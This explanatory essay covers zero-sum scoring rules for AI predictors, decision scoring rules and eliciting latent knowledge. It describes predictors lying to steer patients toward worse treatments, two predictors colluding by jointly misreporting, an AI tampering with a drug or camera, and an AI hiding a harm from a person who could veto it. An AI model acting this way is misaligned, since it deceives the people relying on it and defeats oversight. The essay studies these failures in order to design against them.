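| That B works for 60% of patients | The truth | B | −0.25 | 0.25 |

If she believed the less favourable row instead of the more favourable one, she would still accept Predictor 2's lie and take C, even after hearing the truth about A. The last line of the table shows why predictors can't exploit her optimism. A predictor can get B chosen by exaggerating how well it works, but the clinic then scores the exaggeration against an honest rival's prediction.

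The published version of the paper gives the example of an intensive care unit that can give extra care to patients whose risk of death is 90 per cent without it and 20 per cent with it. A single predictor scored for accuracy does best by claiming that extra care makes death even more likely, because the unit then withholds it, and outcomes are easier to predict when the risk is 90 per cent than when it is 20. If two predictors both put the risk with extra care at 95 per cent, either could raise its expected score by 1.91 by reporting the true figure.

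### Why honesty wins

Hudson's main theorem is about *equilibria*, meaning pairs of reports in which neither predictor could raise its expected payment by changing only its own report. It assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities and that the patient has a single favourite among the true rows, here A. In every equilibrium, she takes A and both predictors describe A truthfully. The proof has three steps.

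1. *Both predictors expect exactly 0.* A predictor that reports every row honestly can't expect less than 0, because no row has a higher expected score than the true one. The two payments add up to 0, so neither predictor can expect more than 0 unless the other expects less.
2. *No row looks better than the true row for A.* If one did, the patient would take some action that at least one predictor had exaggerated. Whichever predictor gave the less attractive row for that action could report it honestly without changing her choice, since she goes by the more attractive row. Its honest row would beat the exaggeration, so it would expect more than 0, which contradicts step 1.
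3. *Neither predictor makes A look worse than it is.* If Predictor 2 did, Predictor 1 could report A honestly. By step 2 nothing looks better than that, so the patient would take A, and Predictor 1 would again expect more than 0.

So she takes A, and a predictor that described A falsely in any other way would lose to its honest rival. Using two predictors avoids Othman and Sandholm's theorem, which ruled out a symmetric rule of this kind for a single predictor.

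The rows for B and C don't affect anyone's payment, so the predictors have no reason to lie about them and only a weak reason to be accurate. But a very large lie would still be risky for the predictor who told it. If Predictor 2 said that B works for only 5 per cent of patients, Predictor 1 could claim 51 per cent. The patient would then take B, and Predictor 1 would expect to win by 0.08, because 51 scores better than 5 when the true rate is 25 per cent. In equilibrium, the predictors can put B's recovery rate anywhere between about 8 and 50 per cent.

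Hudson also gives a rule that makes honesty about every action strictly best. If the predictors disagree about any actions, the decision maker takes one of those actions. In theory they never disagree, so she always takes A. In practice, if one predictor put C's risk to speech at 90 per cent and the other at 90.1, she would have to take C. The main mechanism tolerates small errors much better, because they normally lead her, at worst, to an action almost as good as the best one.

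### Averaging the two reports

A patient may not want to ignore the gloomier of two conflicting reports. Hudson proves that with two predictors, the patient can average the rows instead if her preferences satisfy *Independence*. This means that if she prefers one distribution to another, mixing both with the same third distribution in the same proportion doesn't change her preference. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies this condition.

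When the two predictions are averaged, a predictor that is honest about one treatment may have to exaggerate about the others to get the patient to choose it. Suppose Predictor 2 gives A a false row worth −0.465 to the patient and is honest about B and C. If Predictor 1 is honest about everything, the averages are 0.02 for A and 0.25 for B, so she takes B. But if Predictor 1 reports A honestly and claims that B and C always take away speech, the averages are 0.02 for A, −0.13 for B and −0.48 for C. She then takes A, and Predictor 1 wins 3.22. The clinic never scores its claims about B and C.

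With three or more predictors, a single predictor may be unable to outweigh the rest, so some equilibria can lead to the wrong action. Hudson gives two ways to restore the result: let the predictors cooperate, so that all the others can act together against one that misdescribes the best action, or have the decision maker occasionally leave a randomly chosen predictor out of the average. Since two predictors are enough, there is little reason to use more.

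### Many actions

Conditional predictions stop a forecast from influencing its own outcome only if they describe the actions precisely. Hudson's example is someone choosing a restaurant for lunch. If the predictions cover restaurants but not dishes, a predictor can still push the diner towards a cheap dish by forecasting a disappointing meal. Listing every dish at every restaurant prevents this, but the list becomes very long.

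The decision maker can avoid reading a row for every action by dividing the actions into two halves and asking what will happen if she goes on to choose from each half. She discards the half whose predicted outcome she likes less and divides the other again. The predictors can work out which action she would finally choose from each half, so an honest row for a half is the row for its best action. A thousand treatments need about 10 comparisons and a million need about 20.

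A single comparison can be enough. The decision maker first asks a predictor which action she will take, then compares that action with all the others together. The answer to the first question gets an ordinary accuracy score instead of a zero-sum one. Both methods rely on predictors that can foresee her later choices, which is difficult when the actions are unfamiliar to her too.

### Taking some other actions at random

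Sometimes people also want accurate predictions for actions other than the best one. Hudson mentions a developer who trains an AI system to propose actions but can try only one in each situation. The developer would have to judge the others by their predicted outcomes.

With a single predictor, Chen and colleagues could make honesty strictly best for every action only if the decision maker had some chance of taking each one, including C. With two predictors, she can rule out the actions she would refuse. Suppose the patient takes A with probability 0.98 and B with probability 0.02, and never takes a treatment she likes less than going home. Both predictors then have a strict incentive to be honest about A and B. Her average value falls only from 0.5 to 0.495, and she never gets C. The clinic also doesn't have to divide the scores by the exact probability of each choice.

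This works if her way of randomising meets three conditions. She must not rule out an action because the report about it gets better, or because the report about another action gets worse. If she rules an action out, changes to its row that leave it ruled out must not affect the other probabilities. Hudson proves that she then takes each action as often as she would if she knew the true probabilities.

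### Why the formula is the only one of its kind

Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule can produce these incentives only if it is zero-sum. The first version of the theorem also requires that each predictor do best by honestly describing whichever action people take, whatever the other predictor says. Hudson states this condition explicitly in an account for an online forum.

Without that condition, other formulas qualify, such as one that doubles both payments whenever the two predictors' recovery rates for the chosen treatment are more than 40 percentage points apart. All three steps of the proof still work, so the equilibria are just as good. But if Predictor 2 mistakenly reports that A works for 20 per cent of patients, Predictor 1's expected payment is 0.22 for reporting the true 50 per cent and 0.40 for reporting 61 per cent. Honesty is therefore no longer its best reply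 to a mistaken rival.

Hudson built the condition into the definition in the version published in 2025. That version also covers a slightly wider class of formulas, which may add a term that depends only on the other predictors' reports. This term is harmless because a predictor can't change it.

Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers will have to build in zero-sum scoring deliberately. This follows for symmetric rules, but it doesn't apply to Oesterheld's asymmetric arrangement of one recommender and one forecaster.

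### The experiment

Hudson tested the mechanism in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings supplied the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random utilities read the predictions, believed the more favourable ones, and chose better-looking actions more often. The model being trained could learn from how its predictions changed her choice, so it had the opportunity to learn to steer her.

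Hudson compared ordinary training for accuracy with two kinds of zero-sum training. In the *exact* version, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. In the other, Hudson used *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different predictions from one model and trained each against the other.

| Training | Accuracy for the chosen action | Accuracy across all actions | Decision maker's utility |
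|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Highest of the three | Rose, then fell sharply | Levelled off early |
| Zero-sum, exact | Rose | Rose | Kept rising |
| Zero-sum, dropout | Rose | Rose | Kept rising |

The differences between ordinary training and each zero-sum version were statistically significant. Steering also reinforced itself, because the worse the model's prediction for an action was, the more it gained by steering her away from that action and the less it gained by improving the prediction. Anyone who checked only the predictions for the actions she chose would have picked the ordinary model as the best of the three.

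In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. The exact version corrected it about as well as the historical-data method, which ignores the model's effect on her choices, as if it were predicting only historical data. This follows from the formula, because if the two predictions are identical, their scores cancel for every action. The model then gains nothing by changing her choice and can only learn to be more accurate. The dropout version removed steering faster than either and left her with higher utility, but its advantage over the exact version wasn't statistically significant, while its advantage over the historical-data method was.

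The results held up when Hudson averaged the reports, changed the scoring rule, used more than two predictions or trained the model on historical data first. They are good evidence that the incentives work as the theory predicts in a simple case. However, the simulated decision maker usually had some chance of choosing any of the eight actions, whereas the main theorem is about someone who always takes the best one. Even in the variant that excluded the worse half of the actions, it still chose at random among the rest. Hudson and colleagues' 2026 experiments with images and computer code tested a related method for deciding which outcomes to report, so they don't show what happens when the decision maker always takes the best action.

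### Preferences that a payment can't express

In the 2023 exchange, Oesterheld asked what zero-sum scoring offered that his recommender and forecaster didn't. After talking to Johannes Treutlein, who had worked on the proposal with Hudson, he concluded that one clear advantage of zero-sum scoring is that it works for almost any way of ranking outcome distributions, not just ranking by expected utility.

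The clinic with one dose of a drug would rather toss a coin than choose between Ann and Ben. No payment rule could get a single predictor to recommend the toss, but with two predictors, neither has to recommend anything. Both predict that the toss would give each patient a 50 per cent chance, and the clinic likes that row best, so it tosses the coin. If Predictor 1 claimed that the coin favoured Ann nine times out of ten, the clinic would believe Predictor 2's fairer row, and Predictor 1 would expect to lose 0.51.

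The clinic would have to use the more favourable report for this, not the average. The clinic violates Independence because it prefers a mixture of two equally good options to either one.

The patient's ranking can have sharp cutoffs. For example, she could refuse any treatment with more than a 5 per cent risk to her speech and compare the rest by recovery rate. But the ranking must be stable. If her choice between A and B depended on what she read about C, a treatment she would never take, a predictor could change her decision by misdescribing C, and the clinic would never score that prediction. Oesterheld noted that the predictor wouldn't gain by this, but also that nothing would discourage it.

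Oesterheld didn't think the advantage very important, because he found expected utility far more plausible than the alternatives. A patient who does maximise expected utility still benefits in practice, because she never has to rate an outcome, before or after it happens.

### Predictors that know different things

The theorem applies only when both predictors have the same beliefs. Suppose Predictor 2 knows nothing about the treatments and reports a probability of one third for each outcome. Its log score is then −1.099 whatever happens, which gives Predictor 1 a fixed bonus.

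| She takes | Predictor 1's score if honest | Predictor 2's score | Predictor 1's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.693 | −1.099 | 0.41 |
| B | −0.562 | −1.099 | 0.54 |
| C | −0.325 | −1.099 | 0.77 |

Predictor 1 again scores best if the patient takes C, so it again has an incentive to steer her there. Whether it can do so depends on how she combines the reports. If she averages them, the false report that led her to C with a single predictor still works. If she believes the more favourable row for each treatment, Predictor 2's uninformed rows partly protect her, because they make every treatment look worth at least 0.17. But Predictor 1 can still get her to take B by reporting that A works for only 20 per cent of patients.

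A predictor can gain by influencing people's choices even if its rival has only one blind spot. Hudson's original proposal gives the example of two predictors of how users will rate films, one of which always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The other then gains by getting people to watch *Pulp Fiction*, whether or not they would enjoy it.

Private information also makes honest reports harder to define. Suppose Predictor 1 thinks that A works for half of patients, but knows that the patient will take A only if Predictor 2 has found evidence for it. The clinic will score Predictor 1's forecast for A only if the patient takes A, so Predictor 1 can expect the best score by reporting a chance above 50 per cent. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would keep predictors honest in such situations, and came to doubt that one exists.

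The most practical remedy is to use the same model for both predictors. Hudson and colleagues did this in 2026, which guaranteed that all their predictors had the same information. But each copy must treat the other's report as fixed. A copy that assumes the other will match whatever it reports expects a score of 0 for every possible report, so it has no reason to prefer the truth. According to Hudson, getting a model to treat the other's report as fixed is an open problem.

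Hudson has also suggested letting predictors repeatedly revise their reports in public until each has absorbed what the others know. This might fail because a predictor could lie early to mislead its rivals and profit from their later mistakes. Another possibility is to separate the scores from the decision. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes that experts with private information forecast observable stand-ins for the consequences of each action. For example, the clinic might score forecasts of how patients at another hospital do on all three treatments. The patient could then always take the treatment that looks best, provided the other hospital's patients are enough like her.

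The dropout experiment offers limited reassurance on this point. Training worked even though the two predictions differed, but the differences were random variations within one model, so neither side had a lasting advantage on particular actions. A predictor with better records on treatment C would have such an advantage.

### Collusion

Two predictors can't increase their combined payment by cooperating, because it is always 0. Chun and Shachter show that when a larger group is scored this way, any predictors who disagree with one another can cooperate to profit at the expense of the rest. Suppose one of three predictors thinks a treatment has a 20 per cent chance of success and another thinks it has an 80 per cent chance. If both report 50 per cent, the quadratic score pays them 0.18 more between them than if they had reported honestly, whatever happens, and the third predictor loses that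 amount. The clinic also gets a false impression of agreement.

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper rule could prevent this, but *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) later constructed a class of rules that prevent it. A clinic can avoid the problem more simply by using only two predictors.

This scoring can't so easily prevent collusion between two predictors that want something other than a high score. In the first row of the clinic table, both predictors lied, the patient took C and both scored 0, the same as if they had been honest. Lying therefore doesn't lower their scores as long as both do it. The clinic would see two predictors that agreed with each other and had described C accurately. The only deterrent is the 3.22 that either could gain by telling the truth about A, and a predictor with other goals might give that up.

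In the 2023 discussion, one commenter objected that predictors could hardly keep this up during training, because each update would reward whichever one defected. This is a good objection if training regularly samples honest reports about A. If it never does, no update can reward defecting.

The mechanism also assumes that predictors can only make predictions. A predictor that could also act in the world would have a reason to make its rival's predictions false. For example, it could forecast that treatment A will fail and then tamper with the drug.

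### Whether training produces such predictors

Ordinary training may not find the equilibrium that the theorem describes. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes, each in the direction that improves the score. But a patient who always takes the best-looking treatment doesn't respond to small changes. If both predictors value A at −0.465 and she is taking C, a slightly better report about A doesn't change her choice, so it doesn't improve the score. Training would improve the row for C and leave the false rows unchanged.

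The simulated decision maker in Hudson's experiment avoided this because small changes in a report slightly changed how often she chose each action. Developers could make choices vary in the same way during training, using simulated decisions instead of real patients. But each action must be likely enough to occur in training. If the decision maker would take an action only once in 10⁴⁰ decisions, no training run will include it, and the model will learn nothing from the theoretical penalty for lying about it.

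Training a model only on past records raises a different problem, because the model never practises predicting honestly when it could gain by steering a decision. Hudson suggests adding training cases in which simple AI systems make decisions that the model's predictions can influence. The model might learn to be honest only in those cases, although Hudson considers that a somewhat unnatural way to generalise.

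## Whether people can judge the distributions they are shown

Even if both predictors describe every treatment honestly, the patient still has to read the rows, notice the outcomes that matter to her and weigh them against each other. That is easy with three possible outcomes. But if 20 yes-or-no features distinguish the outcomes, such as whether she can speak, swallow or work, each row has about a million entries. Hudson thinks people start to have trouble with ten or more outcomes, and sometimes with fewer.

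### How people read a distribution

Nobody can read a million probabilities, so someone has to summarise them, and the summary affects what people see. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, tested this with charts of climate forecasts. Their first experiment had 440 participants after exclusions. Some saw a separate line for each of 22 or 9 forecasts. Others saw a median line inside a shaded band, the usual way to show a 95 per cent interval. All participants then picked the pattern that best matched the forecasts.

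When the forecasts were evenly spread, people who saw 22 lines were 64 percentage points more likely to recognise this than people who saw a 95 per cent band with a 50 per cent band inside it. The bands tended to make people assume that the forecasts followed a bell curve, with most near the middle, and that the range of plausible outcomes was narrower. This could matter a great deal in the clinic, because if a treatment leaves half of patients in excellent health and half very ill, a band could lead people to think that most end up somewhere in between.

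The second experiment, with 796 participants, varied the thickness or opacity of nine lines to emphasise forecasts close to many others. People still recognised the overall pattern, but they perceived a narrower range when the extreme forecasts were faint. A designer could therefore make people overlook the worst case without changing the numbers.

Zou and colleagues measured what people saw, but not what they decided. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) cites an argument from earlier research that people who read probabilities accurately don't necessarily make the best decision. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) cites work suggesting that a written note about confidence next to a probability distribution can affect decisions.

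### Choosing the best-looking row

In the 2023 exchange, Hudson argued that an agent maximising a written function is likely to overlook harms because its search favours whatever the function overrates, and that a person comparing distributions has no such bias. A patient who reads that C leaves 90 per cent of people mute can weigh that harm even if nobody thought to write it into a function.

Oesterheld worries that predictors would find actions whose distributions only look good, mainly because the distributions are so large, but also because people make systematic mistakes about risk that a predictor could exploit.

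Suppose a patient treats any risk below 1 per cent as zero. A plan with 50 independent risks of serious harm, each accurately reported as 0.9 per cent, will look safe to her, although the chance of at least one of those harms is 36 per cent. A computer could do the weighing for her if she gave each outcome a number, but then she would be writing a utility function again.

Even random mistakes cause trouble when there are many options. Suppose several actions are equally good, and the patient misjudges each by a random amount from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit. She then picks the one that looks best.

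| Equally good actions | How much she overrates her choice, on average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Overrating an action does no harm if the alternatives are equally good, but it can lead her to reject a better option that she already understands well. If staying at home were 3 units better than any of the 1,000 actions, and she knew its value exactly, she would still choose one of the 1,000 about 74 per cent of the time.

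Choosing from many options can still be worthwhile. If the true values of the 1,000 actions also have a standard deviation of one unit, the action she picks is on average 2.3 units better than a typical one, and she overrates it by another 2.3 units. Hudson's method of repeatedly halving the list reduces the number of comparisons she makes, but it doesn't remove this overrating. If her error about each action stays the same, she still ends up with the action that looks best to her out of all 1,000.

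If the predictor makes the choice, having the patient rate the outcome afterwards avoids this effect. Her rating may also contain a random error, but the predictor can't select actions for that error because it can't predict it. It can still select actions that cause predictable errors, such as bribing her. The effect remains in Oesterheld's design where the patient picks from reported rows, because she selects the best-looking row, as she does in Hudson's.

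Hudson's argument is strongest for a short list of actions that nobody has chosen for their appeal, like the clinic's three treatments. Under zero-sum scoring, the predictors gain nothing from her choosing one action over another, so they have no incentive to make any action look good. Oesterheld's worry applies more to whoever proposes the actions. If an AI system searches through thousands of plans and is rewarded whenever a person accepts one, it will learn which flaws people overlook.

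### Paying predictors to point out what matters

A shorter list of outcomes is easier to judge, but it can leave out the one that matters. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson and colleagues propose rewarding predictors for finding the shortest list that is still safe to rely on.

In their example, someone must decide whether to keep an old software system or install a new one. She values the four possible outcomes at 10 for exceeding the target, 9 for meeting it, 5 for a minor failure and 0 for a major failure. The chances of these outcomes, in the same order, are 5, 65, 25 and 5 per cent with the old system and 45, 30, 5 and 20 per cent with the new one. If a list merges several outcomes, she assumes they are equally likely, and if the two systems tie, she keeps the old one.

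| List she reads | Value of old system | Value of new system | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four outcomes | 7.60 | 7.45 | Old |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | 7.90 | 7.38 | Old |
| Success, failure | 7.40 | 7.75 | New |
| One item covering everything | 6.00 | 6.00 | Old |

Merging the two successes doesn't change her choice, but merging the two failures as well leads her to choose the worse system. The patient in the clinic would also choose the worse treatment if the rows said only "cured" or "not cured". The patient would value a cure at 0.25, halfway between 1 and −0.5, and would therefore value C at 0.225 and A at 0.125, and choose C.

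A list is *settled* if splitting its items further would not change her decision. A single predictor has no reliable incentive to provide the shortest settled list. When no detail would change her mind, that list has only one item, so a payment rule that encourages the shortest settled list must pay most for the one-item list. But the predictor would then also report the one-item list when details would change her mind, and she would never find out because she only sees the result of the action she takes. The theorem assumes that the payment formula can't contain a full description of how she makes decisions.

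With two predictors, a *second opinion* solves the problem. The first predictor proposes a list, and the second can either repeat it or split some of its items. Let *S* be a score between 0 and 1 that is higher for shorter lists. The first predictor receives

2*S*(first list) − *S*(second list), minus 4 if the second list changes her decision.

The second predictor receives the negative of this amount. If *S* is 1 minus a tenth of the number of items, the payments in the software example are as follows.

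| First predictor's list | Second predictor's best reply | First predictor's payment |
|---|---|---|
| One item | Split into success and failure, which changes her choice | −3.0 |
| Success, failure | Split failure into minor and major, which changes her choice | −3.1 |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | Repeat the list | 0.7 |
| All four outcomes | Repeat the list | 0.6 |

The first predictor does best with the three-item list. Hudson and colleagues prove more generally that if each predictor acts in its own interest at every step, the first always proposes a shortest settled list and the second repeats it. The penalty of 4 is always larger than anything the first predictor could gain by shortening the list.

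The theorem assumes that both predictors know the full distribution and what the decision maker would choose after reading any list. It also concerns only her decision, not her understanding. By the paper's definition, another shortest settled list in this example merges "exceeds the target" with "major failure". That list would lead her to choose the old system, as the full list would, but it would give her a strange picture of the risks.

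The second predictor also earns its bonus for any true detail that changes her decision, including one she overreacts to. The first predictor can prevent this by including enough context to keep such details from changing her decision, though this makes the list longer. But if she would still overreact after reading everything, she will make the same mistake with the settled list.

In a second version, the first predictor can answer with a *rebuttal* that splits the list further, and avoids the penalty if this changes her decision back. The predictors then settle on the shortest list that leads to the decision she would make with full information, even if some extra detail could mislead her. In the software example, the single item covering everything qualifies, because the tie happens to be broken in favour of the old system. This version may suit someone who wants the right decision with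 the least reading, but not someone who wants to check why it is right.

### From grouping outcomes to predicting them

Hudson sketched an earlier form of this idea as a debate in which two systems take turns proposing how to group outcomes that have something in common. In equilibrium, the first system would propose the fewest groups for which further splitting wouldn't change the decision maker's mind. One advantage was that the debaters would argue about an existing prediction, so they could only choose which parts of the truth to reveal. Hudson thought the predictors and debaters should probably be separate models, so that the two goals wouldn't interfere with each other.

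The 2026 paper keeps the equilibrium and shows how the same two systems could do both jobs, which is useful when the full distribution is too large to write down. Each predictor gets the second-opinion reward plus a zero-sum score for accuracy. If the predictors' reports would lead to different actions, the mechanism increases the weight on accuracy until a predictor would lose more by misreporting than it could gain by changing the decision.

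Like Hudson's original mechanism, this version requires the predictors to have the same beliefs. It also adds two conditions. First, a shortest settled list must exist, and the measure of its length can't depend on predictions for actions she doesn't take. Second, her decision must stop changing once the lists become detailed enough, which wouldn't happen if she changed her mind with every new detail.

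### What the experiments found

The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A model chose which of an image's 784 pixels to reveal to a second neural network, the judge, which had to identify the digit. Revealing more pixels corresponds to splitting an item on a list. After training, the model revealed about 35 pixels on average, and the judge was right 98.6 per cent of the time.

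However, most of these selections weren't settled. In a separate check, the researchers added up to 32 further pixels, chosen to change the judge's decision as much as possible. Only 41 per cent of the selections led to a decision that stayed the same and matched the judge's decision on the whole image. Stricter training raised the figure to 91 per cent, but the average selection grew from 31 to 72 pixels. So the short selections usually led to the right answer but often lacked the property the theorem describes.

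The problem was worse when the judge was easier to fool. In tests on smaller images, the researchers trained the judge without exposing it to pixels chosen to mislead it. They could then show that 66 per cent of selections were unsettled, up from 22 per cent. If people are as easily swayed by selected facts, they may need much longer lists.

The second set of experiments used computer code. A language model read two solutions to a programming problem and proposed tests, and a weaker model, acting as judge, used the test results to decide which solution was better. When the researchers simply asked Claude Opus 5 for tests, it wrote nearly 14 on average. When they insisted on brevity, it wrote fewer than 2 on average, but the tests were less useful to the judge. Prompts that described the second-opinion or rebuttal game did better on both brevity and usefulness than the ordinary prompts. In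 one comparison of faulty programs, a prompt that explained the rebuttal payments produced 2.5 tests on average, and the judge chose the better program 86 per cent of the time without seeing the code.

The researchers also trained eight open models on the second-opinion payments. The number of tests fell for six of them, including a Granite model that went from 5.2 to 2.5. It rose from 4.0 to 5.0 for the smallest model, apparently because the task was too hard for it. Accuracy fell significantly for only one model, from 94 to 85 per cent.

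All the judges in these experiments were AI models, so we don't yet know whether the method helps people. Training on human judgments would also take a lot of effort, because a person has to decide what they would do after reading each of several lists. Hudson and colleagues suggest using a model to predict most of those decisions. The predictors would then be trained to persuade that model instead of the person, and the model might have weaknesses that the person doesn't.

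### Harm that the predicted observations don't show

A short, accurate list of predicted outcomes can still mislead people if it describes only what they will observe. Suppose the clinic scores its predictor against videos of patients after treatment. An accurate prediction then describes how a patient will look on video, which may be fine even if the patient is in severe pain.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call the general problem *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which is also the title of their report. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. In their example, an AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. But some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake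 or tamper with the camera. The footage would still look fine, as the system correctly predicted.

To predict the footage after tampering, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. The obvious way to get it to report this is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People would train it on cases simple enough that they know the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor represents into human terms, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage.

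| What happened | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the footage is clear | Yes | Yes |
| An obvious theft on camera | No | No |
| A thief left a perfect fake | No | Yes |

Only the last case separates the two, and people can't label it correctly because the fake fools them too. If people make mistakes on the training cases, the human simulator even fits their answers better. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on installing sensors faster than a powerful system can find ways around them.

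Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this in two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the people or systems giving feedback make mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally under that feedback gives the answers they would approve, even when those answers are false. If the feedback is perfect during training but would be wrong in some other situation, training may still produce a model that gives the answers they would approve, even when false. This holds for any training method that does not favor some of the models that perform optimally in training over others.

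The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest model, but not that such training will usually fail. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal calculations. However, the real problem may be harder than the one Friedl and colleagues analyse. They assume that people and the model divide the world into the same variables, but a model might represent the vault in terms that have no simple human translation.

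Scoring two predictors against each other doesn't solve this problem, because both are scored on how well they predict the observations. Hudson and colleagues note that the second-opinion method helps if people would understand the hidden fact once someone pointed it out. But the predictors must also be able to separate outcomes by that fact. If the outcomes are possible camera images, no way of splitting them will distinguish the diamond from a perfect fake.

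Rating the outcome afterwards has the same weakness if the harm stays hidden, because the owner of a fake diamond may be satisfied for years. It can catch harm that people notice, such as a patient being unable to speak.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress, or at least understand clearly why the problem was hard. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later proposed finding the normal reason the diamond appears on camera, then testing whether the same reason explains a new prediction. If a thief had left a fake, the same image would appear for a different reason.

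That approach has since stalled. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it has mostly been set aside. ARC now concentrates on using a neural network's internal structure to estimate its behavior, without assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, also describes the shift, and its author had found it hard to think of concrete ELK experiments on current models. Researchers at Anthropic still list ELK among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

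Other researchers are looking for methods that work in practice without a guarantee. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find patterns inside models that track the truth. Its method is to train a model under evaluators of varying quality and tell the model how good each one is. When people use the model, they ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging. Whether the model would reveal a perfect fake depends on how it generalises from the evaluators it trained with to an ideal evaluator, which nobody could provide.

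## How each method's predictors respond to what they believe about human values

The patient's values determine which row she picks, and a capable predictor will have some idea of those values before it reports anything. In 2023, Hudson and Oesterheld disagreed about whether zero-sum scoring depends less on human values than decision scoring rules do.

### What Hudson and Oesterheld disagreed about

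Hudson first claimed that zero-sum scoring rewards predictors without anyone specifying the decision maker's utility function. Oesterheld replied that decision scoring rules don't need a written function either. The patient only has to rate the outcome she gets, and she can still pick from reported rows, as in Hudson's method. Oesterheld also pointed out that under both methods the predictors' incentives depend on what they believe she wants.

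Part of the trouble is that "specifying a utility function" can mean several different demands on the patient.

| Method | Before the treatment she must | Afterwards she must |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor recommends and gets a fixed share of her rating | Do nothing | Rate one outcome |
| She picks a row, and a decision scoring rule rewards an accurate average | Compare the rows, and put a number on every outcome in the row she picks | Rate one outcome |
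| She picks a row, and two predictors get zero-sum scores | Compare the rows | Do nothing |

Hudson is right that zero-sum scoring never requires a number from her. The clinic only has to record which outcome occurred. But the published version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, which came out after the exchange, still objects that rewarding an expert in proportion to utility "requires specifying their utility function". This objection is too strong for the method in the first line of the table, where she gives one number for something that has already happened to her. It is closer to the truth for the method in the second line, which Oesterheld had offered in answer to Hudson.

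Oesterheld is right that predictors use their beliefs about her values under both methods. But a predictor that gets a share of her rating has to predict how she will feel after the treatment, while predictors under zero-sum scoring have to predict what she will choose now. If she now hates the thought of losing her speech but would get used to it within a year, the predictor that gets a share of her rating may recommend C, while the two zero-sum predictors expect her to choose A and prepare their forecasts accordingly.

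The methods also differ in whether a predictor can gain by changing what she wants. A predictor rewarded with a share of her rating gains if she becomes easier to please. Two equally informed predictors with zero-sum scores each expect a score of 0 whatever she chooses, so neither gains by changing her tastes. This is a better argument for Hudson's side than the one about specification, but it holds only if the two predictors have the same information.

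### What knowing her values is worth

An agent that maximises a written function needs to know only the function. If the function counts only cures, the agent has no reason to find out whether C takes away speech, let alone whether this patient would mind. Her values become useful to the agent if she can veto its choice. C scores 0.9 by the written function and A scores 0.5, so if the agent knows she would object to losing her speech, it gains 0.4 by hiding that effect from her.

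A predictor that receives a share of her rating has a better reason to learn what she wants. Suppose half the clinic's patients are like her and the other half value the mute cure at 0.9. On the scale that adds 0.5 to every value, A averages 1 for everyone, while C averages 0.05 for the first group and 1.31 for the second. A predictor that can't tell the groups apart recommends A to everyone, because C averages only 0.68 across both. If it receives a tenth of each rating, its expected share is 0.1 per patient. If it could tell the groups apart, it would recommend C only to the second group, and its expected share would rise to 0.1155. The patients would also gain, because their average rating would rise from 1 to 1.155.

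A single predictor that the clinic rewards only for accuracy can use the same knowledge against her, because her values determine which false rows will lead her to choose C. Under zero-sum scoring, each predictor can use the knowledge to focus its effort on the rows the clinic is likely to score.

Only the random choice that Chen and colleagues propose makes the predictor's beliefs about her values irrelevant. Every treatment then counts equally in the predictor's expected payment, so the predictor has as much reason to study the worst one as the best.

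### Two ice creams and some mud

Oesterheld's example is a choice between eating chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud. A predictor with a zero-sum score will put little effort into working out what eating mud would be like, because it predicts that nobody will choose mud and so its forecast won't be tested. It still has to put in a little effort, in case its rival could gain by recommending mud.

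Suppose the person wants the best chance of enjoying what she eats. That chance is 90 per cent for chocolate, 80 for strawberry and 1 for mud. If one predictor's forecast for strawberry is bad enough, its rival can win by claiming slightly more than 90 per cent for it, as with treatment B in the clinic. The table gives the forecasts that prevent this.

| Food | True chance she enjoys it | Safe forecasts under the log score | Safe forecasts under the quadratic score |
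|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Strawberry | 80% | About 67% to 90% | 70% to 90% |
| Mud | 1% | Almost anything above 0, up to 90% | 0 to 90% |

A predictor could give mud a 50% chance of being delicious without lowering its score. The scoring rules differ mainly at a forecast of zero probability, where only the log score can give an infinite loss. Hudson notes that the rule that keeps these forecasts most accurate depends on the decision maker's preferences and the true probabilities she expects.

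It is mostly good that predictors are careless about options they would never recommend, such as mud. Someone choosing among a million plans doesn't want predictors to spend equal effort on all of them. Rewarding predictors with a share of her rating directs their effort in much the way she wants, because a recommender has no use for facts about options it would never recommend. Hudson also points out that learning an action is too bad to consider is useful, even without an honest forecast of how bad it is.

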